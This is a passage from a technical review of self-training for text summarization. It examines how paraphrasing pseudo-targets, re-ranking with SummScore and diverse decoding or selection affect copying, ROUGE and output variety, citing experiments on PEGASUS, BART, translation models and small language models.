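A more basic objection to using a large language model as the paraphraser is that it often summarizes better than the model in training, so a developer could use it to write the summaries directly. In Ravaut and colleagues' tests on XSum, ChatGPT's first summary scored 30.48 on ROUGE-1, and PEGASUS's top beam scored 18.77. If PEGASUS improved after ChatGPT had paraphrased its pseudo-targets, some of the improvement might come from what ChatGPT had learned about how people write summaries, which would be distillation more than self-training. The BART paraphraser mostly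 avoids this problem because it learned only from the same unlabelled documents.

### Paraphrasing the same text repeatedly

A model could also paraphrase its own pseudo-targets, which would remove the need for another system, but its paraphrases reflect its preferences just as its summaries do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous result. Although the models could have produced something different at every step, they soon began to alternate between two versions of each sentence.

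In one example, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In the seventh paraphrase, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard". In the eighth, it "acts as a protection", and in the ninth it "serves as a safeguard" again, with nearly the same words around it.

Wang and colleagues measured the pattern with the edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They calculated it between each paraphrase and the one two steps earlier, averaged the results and subtracted the average from 1. The resulting score, $\tau$, is 1 if a model alternates perfectly between two texts. For English sentences, it was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

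The models also became more certain of each next paraphrase as the process went on, and paraphrases sampled at the same step became more alike. Switching between four prompts or four different models did not break the cycle. Raising the temperature increased the differences, but the alternation persisted until the output became nonsense. Prompting for more grammatical variety lowered $\tau$ from 0.80 to 0.67. Randomly swapping words in 5% of the text lowered it from 0.77 to 0.62, whereas replacing words with synonyms had little effect. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model the previous version of the text and asked for something different from both that and the current version, it settled into a cycle of three.

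The cycle may come partly from how the researchers chose the paraphrases. At each step they sampled ten and continued with the most probable one, which favors the model's existing preferences. Continuing with the least probable one weakened the cycle but changed the meaning more. They recommend choosing at random, which reduced the repetition with little loss of meaning.

These experiments involve no training, so they do not show what would happen over several rounds of self-training. They suggest that a model that paraphrases its own pseudo-targets would add less variety than the number of paraphrases implies. It would replace copied sentences with a few recurring phrasings, which retraining would then reinforce. Paraphrasing a summary that is already a paraphrase might even undo the change. The method of Ravaut and colleagues is less prone to these problems because its paraphraser is a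 separate model and, unless *x* is 100%, rewrites only the most extractive pseudo-targets, so it usually leaves well-reworded summaries unchanged.

### Checking the meaning

Developers can check paraphrases automatically and discard the bad ones. A common check tests for entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. FactCC, for example, is a classifier that labels each sentence of a summary as consistent or inconsistent with the source. Such a check can catch an invented detail but not an omission. "The council closed the bridge because of cracks" entails "The council closed the bridge", even though the second sentence omits the reason. Running the check in both directions would detect the omission. The result also depends on which text serves as the source. A paraphrase that replaced Monday's closure with the earlier ones would pass a check against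 the article, which mentions both, but fail a check against the original pseudo-target.

Question-answering checks generate questions about the details of a summary and compare the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. They can detect a wrong name or date even in a sentence that is otherwise fine. But they only check details the questions cover, so if the questions are mostly about people, places and things, they can miss a change from "may close" to "will close". QAFactEval combines this method with entailment.

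One of these checks can show an improvement where the other shows a decline. Ravaut and colleagues applied both to the summaries that SummScore selected. On SAMSum, these summaries scored lower than PEGASUS's top beams on FactCC (96.28% of sentences accepted, compared with 98.35%) but higher on QAFactEval (3.50, compared with 3.26). The two checks also gave opposite results on WikiHow. Ravaut and colleagues report neither check for the paraphrased pseudo-targets, where a change in meaning is more likely.

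A similarity threshold needs less computation. Dal Bianco and colleagues averaged four measures of overlap in characters, words and short sequences, and kept a paraphrase only if the average was between 0.3 and 0.95. The upper limit removes near-copies and the lower one removes texts that differ too much from the original, both of which they found in GPT-4o's output. But these measures do not detect a small change that reverses the meaning. "The old bridge is safe" and "The old bridge is not safe" have an average similarity of about 0.8, so the filter would accept one as a paraphrase of the other. It can also reject a good paraphrase that changes much of the wording. Using a language model to compare the texts' meanings, as Radliński and colleagues did, handles thorough rewording better. This clearly exposed the failed back-translations, although a high average similarity does not rule out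 a wrong fact in an individual text.

Hong and colleagues filtered paraphrased questions with a question-answering model. They trained the model on 100,000 of the questions, had it answer the remaining 1.9 million, and ranked these by its confidence. They discarded the 300,000 with the highest confidence, which they expected to be mostly copies, and the 300,000 with the lowest, which they expected to be mostly unanswerable. Training on questions from the middle of the ranking gave an F1 score of 58.5 on SQuAD, compared with 57.1 for a random selection.

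Training on only the least confident of the discarded questions still gave 55.3, but training on only the most confident gave 44.9. For this task, questions that were too easy hurt performance far more than questions that made little sense, which supports accepting some errors for the sake of variety. It would be risky to assume the same for summaries, where a changed fact in a target teaches the model to change facts.

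### How much copying remains

The three-type example can show how much paraphrasing it takes to hold copying down. The selector there keeps the more copied of two random summaries, so a share of copies $c$ becomes $1-(1-c)^2$. Suppose that before each round of training, a paraphraser turns some of the selected copies into free rewrites, and that these make up 12.5% of all the targets. Suppose also that the retrained model learns the distribution of its targets exactly. Then

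$$c_{t+1}=1-(1-c_t)^2-0.125.$$

| Round | Copies | Light edits | Free rewrites | Copies without paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.715 | 0.150 | 0.135 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.794 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.974 |
| 3 | 0.832 | 0.022 | 0.146 | 0.999 |
| In the long run | 0.854 | 0 | 0.146 | 1 |

Copying still increases, but it levels off. To find the level, let $u=1-c$ be the share of summaries that are not copies. When the shares no longer change,

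$$u=u^2+0.125,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4\times 0.125}}{2}.$$

The solutions are about 0.146 and 0.854. With $u=0.146$, copies make up 85.4% of the summaries, and the model returns to this level after a small disturbance. A model that starts out copying everything, as PEGASUS nearly does, falls toward this level, with copy shares of 0.875, 0.859 and 0.855 in the first three rounds. The other solution, with 14.6% copies, is a tipping point. If a model starts below it, the paraphraser removes copies faster than the selector adds them, and copying dies out.

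The paraphraser adds free rewrites, but the selector still eliminates the light edits. The final model's outputs are more varied than those of a model that only copies, but less varied than the base model's.

If the paraphraser rewrites a share $q$ of all targets instead of 12.5%, the square root becomes $\sqrt{1-4q}$. At $q=0.25$, copying levels off at one half. Above 0.25 the equation has no solution, and copying disappears whatever its starting level. A small increase in paraphrasing can therefore have a large effect near that value. But the threshold depends heavily on the selector. If the selector keeps the most copied of 20 summaries, $u^2$ becomes $u^{20}$, and the paraphraser would have to rewrite more than 81% of the targets to eliminate copying. At 12.5%, copies would level off at 87.5%, so the only rewrites left would be those the paraphraser had just supplied.

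All these figures are optimistic because they assume exact learning. The BART students trained on another model's summaries copied more than their targets did, and PEGASUS learned only a small part of the rewording in its paraphrased pseudo-targets. If only half of the rewrites survived retraining and the rest reverted to copies, the effective $q$ would be 6.25%, and copying would level off at 93.3%.

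## What paraphrasing did in the summarization experiments

Paraphrasing made the pseudo-targets much less extractive, but PEGASUS picked up very little of the new wording. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, Ravaut and colleagues paraphrased a quarter of the pseudo-targets, which brought the share of new bigrams in the whole set to about 10%. After one round of self-training, only 0.66% of the bigrams in PEGASUS's summaries were new, slightly less than before. On XSum, where every pseudo-target was a paraphrase, PEGASUS's share rose from 0.44% to 3.20%, roughly a tenth of the 30.30% in the paraphrases. Mean ROUGE improved on all four datasets, so the experiments are better evidence that self-training raises ROUGE than that paraphrasing prevents copying.

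### ROUGE scores after self-training

Each round used 50,000 training documents, except on SAMSum, which has only 14,732 training conversations. At test time, a user can take the top beam or use SummScore to choose among the 20 beam-search candidates, which Ravaut and colleagues call re-ranking. On CNN and Daily Mail, scores rose after each of the three rounds with both methods.

| CNN and Daily Mail | ROUGE-1, top beam | ROUGE-1, re-ranked | Mean ROUGE, top beam | Mean ROUGE, re-ranked |
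|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 35.47 | 36.92 | 26.99 | 28.38 |
| Round 1 | 36.68 | 38.75 | 27.98 | 29.88 |
| Round 2 | 38.17 | 39.49 | 29.40 | 30.59 |
| Round 3 | 38.47 | 39.76 | 29.63 | 30.80 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first two rounds. The mean ROUGE of the top beam rose by 0.99 points in the first round, 1.42 in the second and 0.23 in the third. Re-ranking still added 1.17 points after three rounds, compared with 1.39 at the start, so the candidates still differed a good deal in quality. The gains therefore do not seem to have shrunk mainly because the candidates became more alike, which is the explanation in the theory of curated data.

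A simpler explanation is that PEGASUS was learning to copy the opening of each article. Copying the first three sentences scores 40.05 on ROUGE-1 in the same tests, slightly more than three rounds of self-training with re-ranking. On this dataset, SummScore's weights were tuned to pick candidates that resemble the first three sentences, so every round trained PEGASUS on summaries that tended to resemble them. A model that increasingly copied the opening would level off at about 40, as PEGASUS did. Ravaut and colleagues do not report how much of each summary came from the opening, which would show whether this happened.

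The paper instead emphasizes the comparison with earlier unsupervised systems. With re-ranking, PEGASUS outscored two of them and came within 1% of the best, FAR-RW, which scored 40.13. But FAR-RW scored barely higher than the three copied sentences, so on news articles a system can nearly match the best of these scores without rewording anything.

The gains were smaller on the other datasets, where there was only one round.

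| Mean ROUGE | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | WikiHow | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training, top beam | 26.99 | 11.83 | 16.46 | 18.57 |
| After one round, top beam | 27.98 | 12.09 | 16.92 | 18.92 |
| Before self-training, re-ranked | 28.38 | 12.45 | 17.17 | 19.92 |
| After one round, re-ranked | 29.88 | 12.60 | 17.27 | 20.67 |

One round of self-training raised the top beam's score by 2% to 4%. Re-ranking the original model's candidates helped more on every dataset and required no retraining. Self-training is therefore worth the extra training only if it also improves the re-ranked results. It improved them by 1.50 points on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.75 on SAMSum, but only 0.15 on XSum and 0.10 on WikiHow. Ravaut and colleagues tested their re-ranking gains for statistical significance but report no such tests for self-training, so the two smallest differences may be due to chance.

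Some individual scores also dropped. On XSum, the top beam's ROUGE-2 fell from 2.86 to 2.76. On WikiHow, BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of the human-written one, fell from 84.98 to 84.89.

### The cost of paraphrasing the targets

To choose how many pseudo-targets to paraphrase, Ravaut and colleagues applied the paraphraser to different shares of the selected summaries of test articles, always starting with the most extractive. They compared the results with the human-written summaries without retraining the model.

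| CNN and Daily Mail, share paraphrased | Mean ROUGE | New words (%) | New bigrams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.38 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 12.5% | 27.61 | 1.95 | 5.29 |
| 25% (used for training) | 26.85 | 3.73 | 9.71 |
| 50% | 25.37 | 7.29 | 18.34 |
| 100% | 22.46 | 14.01 | 35.18 |

The cost and the gain are both almost exactly proportional to the share. If $q$ is the fraction of summaries paraphrased, the table fits

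$$\text{mean ROUGE}\approx 28.38-5.92\,q,\qquad \text{new bigrams (\%)}\approx 0.94+34.24\,q.$$

For $q=0.25$, this gives 26.90 and 9.50, close to the actual 26.85 and 9.71. Mean ROUGE falls by about 0.17 points for each additional percentage point of new bigrams, whether the share is small or large.

When typical summaries are replaced with paraphrases, the loss in score should be proportional to the number replaced, because the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. Starting with the most extractive summaries could have changed this by making the first paraphrases more worthwhile than later ones. It hardly did, probably because nearly all of PEGASUS's summaries were about equally extractive.

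Ravaut and colleagues describe their chosen shares as an ideal balance between ROUGE and abstractiveness. But the trade-off between the two is linear, so the figures alone give no reason to prefer 25%. At that share, the targets score 26.85, nearly the same as PEGASUS's original top beams, so the ROUGE gained by selecting good summaries roughly offsets the ROUGE lost to paraphrasing. Matching the top beams would be a sensible rule, but it does not explain the choice of 12.5% on SAMSum, where paraphrasing 25% would have left the targets at 18.88, still above the top beams' 18.57.

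A more serious limitation is that these figures describe the targets, not the models trained on them. A developer needs to know how much abstractiveness the retrained model gains, and how much ROUGE it loses, as the share of paraphrases grows. Ravaut and colleagues trained with only one share per dataset, and the results below suggest that the model's trade-off is very different from that of the targets.

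### Why the cost differs between datasets

On XSum, paraphrasing every summary raised ROUGE, which is why Ravaut and colleagues used a share of 100% there.

| | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | WikiHow | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bigrams in human-written summaries (%) | 51.05 | 83.33 | 77.45 | 79.02 |
| New bigrams in selected summaries (%) | 0.94 | 0.60 | 2.47 | 1.73 |
| The same, all paraphrased (%) | 35.18 | 30.30 | 17.13 | 37.45 |
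| Mean ROUGE of selected summaries | 28.38 | 12.45 | 17.17 | 19.92 |
| The same, all paraphrased | 22.46 | 12.98 | 16.75 | 15.95 |

The human-written summaries explain part of the difference. A copied summary can match them only on bigrams that the human writer also took from the article. These make up about half of the bigrams in the human-written summaries on CNN and Daily Mail, and about a sixth on XSum. Copying therefore raises ROUGE scores a lot on the first dataset and little on the second. Paraphrasing the selected summaries lowered their ROUGE-2 score from 15.03 to 11.07 on CNN and Daily Mail. On XSum, where the score was already very low, it rose from 3.02 to 3.60.

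SAMSum does not fit this explanation. Its human-written summaries are nearly as novel as XSum's, yet paraphrasing every summary lowered mean ROUGE by a fifth. WikiHow's summaries are similarly novel, and its small drop in ROUGE probably reflects how little the paraphraser changed.

The paraphraser's replacement words must also matter, and a rough calculation can separate the two effects. On CNN and Daily Mail, 17.28% of the words in a paraphrase are absent from the original pseudo-target. If none of these new words matched the human-written summary, and everything else stayed the same, ROUGE-1 would fall by 17.28%, from 36.92 to about 30.5. The table repeats the calculation for each dataset.

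| ROUGE-1 | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | WikiHow | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected summaries | 36.92 | 19.62 | 26.40 | 28.22 |
| All paraphrased, if no new word matched | 30.5 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| All paraphrased, actual | 29.72 | 20.19 | 25.59 | 22.84 |

On CNN/Daily Mail and SAMSum, the actual scores are close to what they would be if the new words almost never matched. On XSum, the new words must have matched at least as often as the words they replaced. The calculation assumes that paraphrasing left the length unchanged and that the replaced words had matched as often as the rest. It also combines new-word shares from training documents with scores on test documents, but the contrast between XSum and SAMSum is too large for these approximations to explain.

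The reason for the contrast is less certain. PEGASUS's summary of a BBC article often gives a detail where the human-written one gives the main event. In the example Ravaut and colleagues print, PEGASUS's summary is about a minister's statement on a blast at a vehicle repair unit, while the human-written one reports an explosion at a police headquarters in the Turkish city of Diyarbakir. A paraphraser trained to turn one important sentence into another may sometimes bring such a summary closer to the main event. In a chat, two important lines often come from different speakers and give different information, so turning one into the other would be more likely to lose the point. The SAMSum paraphraser also had far fewer documents to learn from.

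### How far ROUGE penalizes rewording

ROUGE gives a good synonym and an invented fact the same score if neither appears in the human-written summary. The 5.92-point drop on CNN and Daily Mail could therefore mean that the summaries were worse, or that they were equally good but shared fewer words with the human-written ones.

Other systems have reworded text with a much smaller drop in ROUGE. When Zhang and colleagues made the attention of their BART teacher less sharp, its share of new bigrams on the same dataset rose from 23.6% to 36.8%, while its mean ROUGE fell by only 0.3 points. At the paraphraser's rate, the same increase would have lowered ROUGE by about 2.3 points. BART had learned from human-written summaries, so its new wording was presumably closer to what people write. Much of the paraphraser's loss therefore seems to come from its choice of words, and can't be explained only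 by copied text automatically scoring higher.

The XSum results also weakly suggest that ROUGE undervalues rewording. After one round, PEGASUS had a lower mean ROUGE than the original model with re-ranking (12.09 versus 12.45) but a higher BERTScore (86.03 versus 85.92). The two measures gave opposite rankings only on XSum, which is also the dataset where self-training added the most new wording. BERTScore can give credit for synonyms, so we would expect this pattern if some of the new wording was good. However, the difference in BERTScore is tiny, and Ravaut and colleagues report no BERTScore for the paraphrases themselves.

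A more direct check would compare each paraphrase with the pseudo-target it came from. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* that metrics that don't need a reference text judge paraphrases better than those that do. A developer could use such a metric to measure whether the paraphrase kept the meaning, and use ROUGE to measure the quality of the original summary.

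### What PEGASUS learned from the paraphrases

The retrained model's own summaries contained only a small fraction of the new wording in its targets.

| New bigrams (%) | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | WikiHow | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS before self-training | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Pseudo-targets, including paraphrases | 9.71 | 30.30 | 9.82 | 5.85 |
| PEGASUS after one round | 0.66 | 3.20 | 1.80 | 1.51 |
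| Human-written summaries | 51.05 | 83.33 | 77.45 | 79.02 |

On XSum, PEGASUS closed about 9% of the gap between its own summaries and its targets. It closed 8% on WikiHow and 4% on SAMSum, and on CNN and Daily Mail it moved slightly in the wrong direction. (The figures for the targets come from test articles, so that they are comparable with the model's, but the actual training targets went through the same procedure.)

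More rounds helped a little, raising the share of new bigrams on CNN and Daily Mail from 0.66% after the first round to 1.49% after the second and 1.72% after the third. Even these figures may overstate the rewording, because a model that copies two sentences from separate places in the article creates a new bigram from the last word of the first and the first word of the second. Three sentences copied this way and totalling 55 words, the average length of the human-written summaries, contain 54 bigrams. If the count runs across sentence boundaries, two of those, or 3.7%, are new.

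Counting single words avoids this problem. The share of words in PEGASUS's CNN and Daily Mail summaries that were absent from the article rose from 0.19% before self-training to 0.68% after three rounds, or from about one word in 530 to one in 150. For human writers, it is one in eight. The paraphrases had some effect, but a reader would hardly notice it. On XSum, the share of new words rose from 0.20% to 1.49% in a single round.

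Beam search could explain this result on CNN and Daily Mail, but it can't on XSum. Three quarters of the CNN and Daily Mail targets were still copied summaries, so a model that had learned the mixture well would give most of its probability to copying, and beam search would return a copy almost every time. On XSum, all the targets were paraphrases.

At each word, copying could still have been more likely than rewording. About 79% of the words in the XSum paraphrases also occur in the original pseudo-target. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.8 to the next word of the article at every step and divide the remaining 0.2 equally among ten alternatives. If it generated 20-word summaries by random sampling, they would contain four new words on average, and only about 1% would be exact copies. But the exact copy would still be the most probable single summary, 40 times as probable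 as any given version with one word changed. Beam search would therefore return the copy, even if the model had learned exactly how often to reword.

This would also explain why the problem persists from one round to the next. Each round's candidates also come from beam search, so a rewording the model has learned can't enter the next targets unless beam search returns it. Sampling from the retrained model would show whether it has learned such rewordings, but Ravaut and colleagues used beam search for all their self-trained models.

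Alternatively, PEGASUS may not have trained long enough. Its pre-training covered hundreds of millions of documents and rewarded copying to some extent, and 50,000 paraphrases may be too few to undo that. The slow increase over three rounds on CNN and Daily Mail fits this explanation. A second and third round on XSum would have been more informative, because the paraphraser rewrote all the targets there and the first round had a clear effect.

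### Re-ranking removed much of the new wording

Before self-training, SummScore selected summaries that copied less than PEGASUS's top beams, with more new bigrams on all four datasets. After one round of self-training, when PEGASUS was rewording more, the selected summaries had fewer new bigrams than the top beams on three of the four.

| New bigrams (%) | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum | WikiHow | SAMSum |
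|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training, top beam | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Before self-training, re-ranked | 0.94 | 0.60 | 2.47 | 1.73 |
| After one round, top beam | 0.66 | 3.20 | 1.80 | 1.51 |
| After one round, re-ranked | 0.43 | 1.99 | 1.71 | 2.18 |

The early increase in new bigrams on the two news datasets probably came from combining existing text rather than rewording it. SummScore seems to have favored summaries that joined passages from different parts of the article, which creates new bigrams without new words. The share of new words stayed at 0.19% on CNN/Daily Mail and went from 0.20% to 0.19% on XSum. On WikiHow and SAMSum it rose but stayed below 1%.

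After self-training, the candidates included some rewording, but re-ranking with SummScore tended to remove it. On XSum, re-ranking lowered the share of new words from 1.49% to 0.66%. On CNN and Daily Mail after three rounds, it lowered the share from 0.68% to 0.11%, which is less than PEGASUS had before any self-training. This re-ranked model had the highest ROUGE-1 score of the self-trained models on these articles, 39.76.

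Ravaut and colleagues acknowledge that re-ranking makes the self-trained models less abstractive, but write that these models are still more abstractive than the original PEGASUS. Measured by the share of new bigrams, this is true on XSum, WikiHow and SAMSum. On CNN and Daily Mail, however, the re-ranked summaries had 0.43% new bigrams after the first round, about half the original PEGASUS's 0.89%. The share rose slightly above 0.89% only in the second and third rounds.

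This is better evidence of a preference for copying than the first selection, because SummScore now had an alternative to reject. The preference may also have grown. Ravaut and colleagues searched for new weights after every round, and by the third round on CNN and Daily Mail, BERTScore with the source had risen from 43% of the total weight to 81%. The rest was on other measures of similarity to the source, with none on low repetition or typical length.

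The order of the steps makes this worse in self-training. Because the paraphraser comes after SummScore, the rewording PEGASUS learned in one round reaches the next targets only if SummScore selects it, and most of it is probably rejected. The paraphraser then has almost no earlier rewording to build on, which may be another reason three rounds achieved so little. Paraphrasing some candidates before the selection would not help, since SummScore would tend to reject those too. A selector that rewarded new wording, or at least did not compare the candidates' phrasing with the article's, would be more likely to keep the reworded summaries.

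### The accuracy of the self-trained summaries

The study's favorable human ratings are for re-ranking. The three raters who compared SummScore's choices with the top beams for factual consistency also compared them for informativeness. The two summaries were identical for seven of the 50 articles. On average, the raters found SummScore's choice more informative for about 21 articles and the top beam for 11, with 18 ties. In a second comparison, of summaries from a version of PEGASUS fine-tuned on XSum, they preferred SummScore's choice for 24 articles and the top beam for about 6. Neither comparison included a self-trained model or a paraphrase.

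The automatic checks of factual consistency also used only the original PEGASUS, with and without re-ranking. Ravaut and colleagues therefore provide no direct evidence on whether the self-trained models are accurate, even though those models train on paraphrases that may contain invented details. The risk is small on CNN and Daily Mail, because a model that copies almost everything has few chances to invent details. It is greater on XSum, where the 1.49% of new words could be good synonyms or details that PEGASUS learned to make up. The higher ROUGE and BERTScore results are only weak evidence that the summaries are accurate.

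### The missing comparison

Ravaut and colleagues report no results for PEGASUS trained on the same documents with the selected summaries left unparaphrased, so their results don't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. They conclude that paraphrasing "helps maintain some degree of abstractiveness" by comparing the self-trained models with the original PEGASUS, which had no self-training.

This comparison may be absent because self-training was a secondary part of the study. Ravaut and colleagues published the study at a computational linguistics conference in 2023, and its abstract includes only the re-ranking results. The instructions they provide with their code cover how to generate, score and re-rank candidates, but not self-training or paraphrasing.

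Without a comparison to plain self-training, the experiments don't show whether it would have made PEGASUS copy more, which is the drift that paraphrasing is supposed to prevent. They also don't show how paraphrasing affected the retrained model's ROUGE. On CNN and Daily Mail, paraphrasing lowered the mean ROUGE of the targets from 28.38 to 26.85, so plain self-training might have produced a higher-scoring model. PEGASUS scored 27.98 after the first round, more than the targets it learned from, as expected if it mostly imitated the copied summaries and not the paraphrases. On XSum, paraphrasing raised the score of the targets to 12.98, but the retrained model reached only 12.09, and these figures don't show whether it would have scored higher or lower without the paraphrases.

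Even without the second run, it is very probable that paraphrasing increased abstractiveness on XSum. Only 0.19% of the words in the selected summaries were new before paraphrasing, while 1.49% of the words in PEGASUS's summaries were new after it trained on the paraphrases. Nothing else in the procedure would teach a model to use new words, and the experiments with BART suggest that students normally copy more than their targets do.

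On CNN and Daily Mail, PEGASUS's share of new bigrams was 0.89% before self-training. With paraphrasing, it was 0.66% after one round and 1.72% after three. Plain self-training could at worst have lowered the share to 0%, so paraphrasing can have contributed at most 0.66 percentage points in the first round and 1.72 after all three. Human writers reach 51% on this dataset.

PEGASUS was a poor choice for testing the remedy because it rarely reworded to begin with, so self-training could hardly reduce its rewording. A model that rewords freely would be a better test because its rewording could decline clearly in a run without paraphrasing, and a run with paraphrasing could then show how much of that decline the remedy prevents.

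## Other ways to add diversity to self-training

Paraphrasing rewrites the pseudo-target after the selector has chosen it. A developer can also generate more varied candidates, select for variety, add noise during training, or mix human-written examples into the training data. Much of the evidence comes from translation models built between 2018 and 2021, but researchers have since tested several of the same ideas on newer language models.

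### Generating more varied candidates

The simplest change is to replace plain beam search. Diverse beam search divides the beams into groups and penalizes each group for choosing the same tokens as earlier groups. Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from the most probable ones. Ravaut and colleagues tried both methods on CNN and Daily Mail articles and used SummScore to choose among the candidate summaries.

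| Decoding method | Candidates | Mean ROUGE, first candidate | Mean ROUGE, selected summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 20 | 26.99 | 28.38 |
| Diverse beam search | 20 | 26.01 | 27.87 |
| Nucleus sampling | 20 | 24.03 | 27.11 |
| All three pooled | 60 | | 28.59 |

Selection improves nucleus sampling the most, by about 3 points, but the result is still worse than with beam search. Pooling candidates from all three methods did best, probably because the pool was larger. When the pool had only 15 candidates, five from each method, the selected summaries scored 27.87, compared with 28.33 for 15 candidates from beam search alone.

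Nucleus sampling lowers ROUGE slightly less than paraphrasing a quarter of the targets, which reduced their score to 26.85. It is unclear whether nucleus sampling would also reduce copying, because Ravaut and colleagues report no novelty figures for the sampled summaries and did not train on them.

Translation researchers had already tested whether a model learns more from varied outputs. They used back-translation in its original sense, where a model translates human-written sentences from the target language into the source language. The machine translation then becomes the training input, and the human-written sentence is the target. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) added 24 million such pairs to 5.2 million real English-German ones. They also tried adding noise to the beam-search output by deleting some words, replacing others with a filler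 and slightly shuffling the order.

| Method for generating the English input | BLEU, average of five test sets | Perplexity of the generated English |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 31.00 | |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Sampling from the 10 likeliest tokens | 32.94 | 87 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |
| Beam search with added noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |

The perplexities come from a language model trained on human-written text, which gave real English a perplexity of 75. By this measure, beam search produced text that was more predictable than human writing, and the final model learned less from it. Unrestricted sampling worked better despite obvious mistakes, such as a "Mr President" that had no counterpart in the German. The final model still learned to produce correct German because these mistakes were in its input.

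Mistakes in the targets do more harm than mistakes in the inputs, which may explain why He and colleagues got slightly better results with beam search than with sampling. But their small dataset, only 100,000 real pairs, may also explain it. When Edunov and colleagues reduced their own data to 80,000 pairs, beam search did better for them too, probably because the model generating the translations was so poor that sampling added too many errors. The two studies therefore don't show how much it matters whether the synthetic text is the input or the target.

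*Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) attributes some of the unnatural sentences produced by sampling to label smoothing, a training technique that reserves a little probability for every word. Sampling from the 50 best beam-search outputs beat plain beam search but took more computation. Excluding unlikely outputs from sampling was an alternative that required less computation. *Data Diversification* (2019) trained several models separately and added their varied translations to the original data. Synthetic targets helped more than synthetic inputs in that work, and using both helped most, so varied synthetic targets are not inherently harmful.

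For open-ended text, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search. But sampling does not automatically keep self-training diverse. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) had two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, continue Wikipedia passages. In each of nine rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the previous round's continuations. They measured perplexity on real text, which began at about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2. They also measured variety with a score that is higher when a text repeats fewer of its own phrases, and is 89 for human text.

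| Decoding method | GPT-2: final perplexity | GPT-2: variety, start to end | SmolLM2: final perplexity | SmolLM2: variety, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 78.1 | 17 to 11 | 88.9 | 7 to 3 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 88 to 25 | 23.7 | 83 to 24 |
| Nucleus sampling | 49.0 | 92 to 87 | 21.8 | 87 to 47 |
| Sampling from the 50 likeliest tokens | 48.4 | 85 to 70 | 19.0 | 83 to 57 |
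| Unrestricted sampling | 58.6 | 95 to 100 | 14.8 | 91 to 92 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 hardly changes a single text, but the effect compounds over rounds of self-training. If each model learned its training text exactly, nine rounds at 0.9 would sharpen the model as much as one round at a temperature of about 0.39 (0.9⁹).

Unrestricted sampling avoided this narrowing. SmolLM2's text stayed close to human writing, but GPT-2's became incoherent, and its score for resemblance to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. A weak model seems to need some restriction on its sampling, as in the translation experiments with little data. Drayson and colleagues used no selector, and their models have only 117 and 360 million parameters, so their figures are weak evidence of how fast a large model would drift.

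### Selecting for variety

A selector normally keeps one output per input. It could keep several, but beam-search outputs for the same input tend to be near-copies. In *Mixup Decoding for Diverse Machine Translation* (2021), a student model trained on a teacher's best translation of each sentence scored 27.28 BLEU. Training on the teacher's top five beam-search translations raised the score to 27.46, and training on five translations that were more varied raised it to 27.83. The varied translations helped more than the beam-search ones, although all the differences are small. The experiment used distillation, but the synthetic text was the target, as it is in self-training.

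A more ambitious approach is to score each candidate against the others. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the model generates a set of responses and a reward model, which estimates how much people would like each response, scores them. Responses in the top $\rho$ percent of the range between the lowest and highest scores form an acceptable set $Y_c$, and those in the bottom $\rho$ percent form a poor set $Y_r$. With scores from 0 to 10 and $\rho=30$, acceptable means 7 or more and poor means 3 or less. The method then picks the most unusual acceptable response and the most predictable poor one. If the measure of unusualness is the model's own probability, this gives

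$$y_c=\arg\min_{y\in Y_c}p(y\mid x),\qquad y_r=\arg\max_{y\in Y_r}p(y\mid x).$$

Training uses the formula from direct preference optimization (DPO) to raise the probability of $y_c$ relative to $y_r$. DPO normally contrasts the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

In one test, the model had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The table shows distinct names, cities and occupations as a percentage of valid outputs, averaged over the three. For this test, the selector checked only the format, and the diverse version favored responses with rare words.

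| Training method | Responses generated once | New responses throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training on valid outputs | 17.4 | 17.1 |
| DPO | 20.4 | 8.5 |
| Diverse selection | 45.0 | 54.1 |

Generating new responses throughout training resembles self-training with many short rounds. In this setup, responses lost most of their variety under ordinary DPO but became somewhat more varied under diverse selection.

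The number of different first names rose from about 1,390 to 2,210 after plain self-training. The original model's score of 24.1 suggests that variety fell, but the scores are misleading because they come from samples of different sizes. Only 46% of the original model's 10,000 outputs were valid, compared with almost 100% after self-training, and a larger sample contains more repeats.

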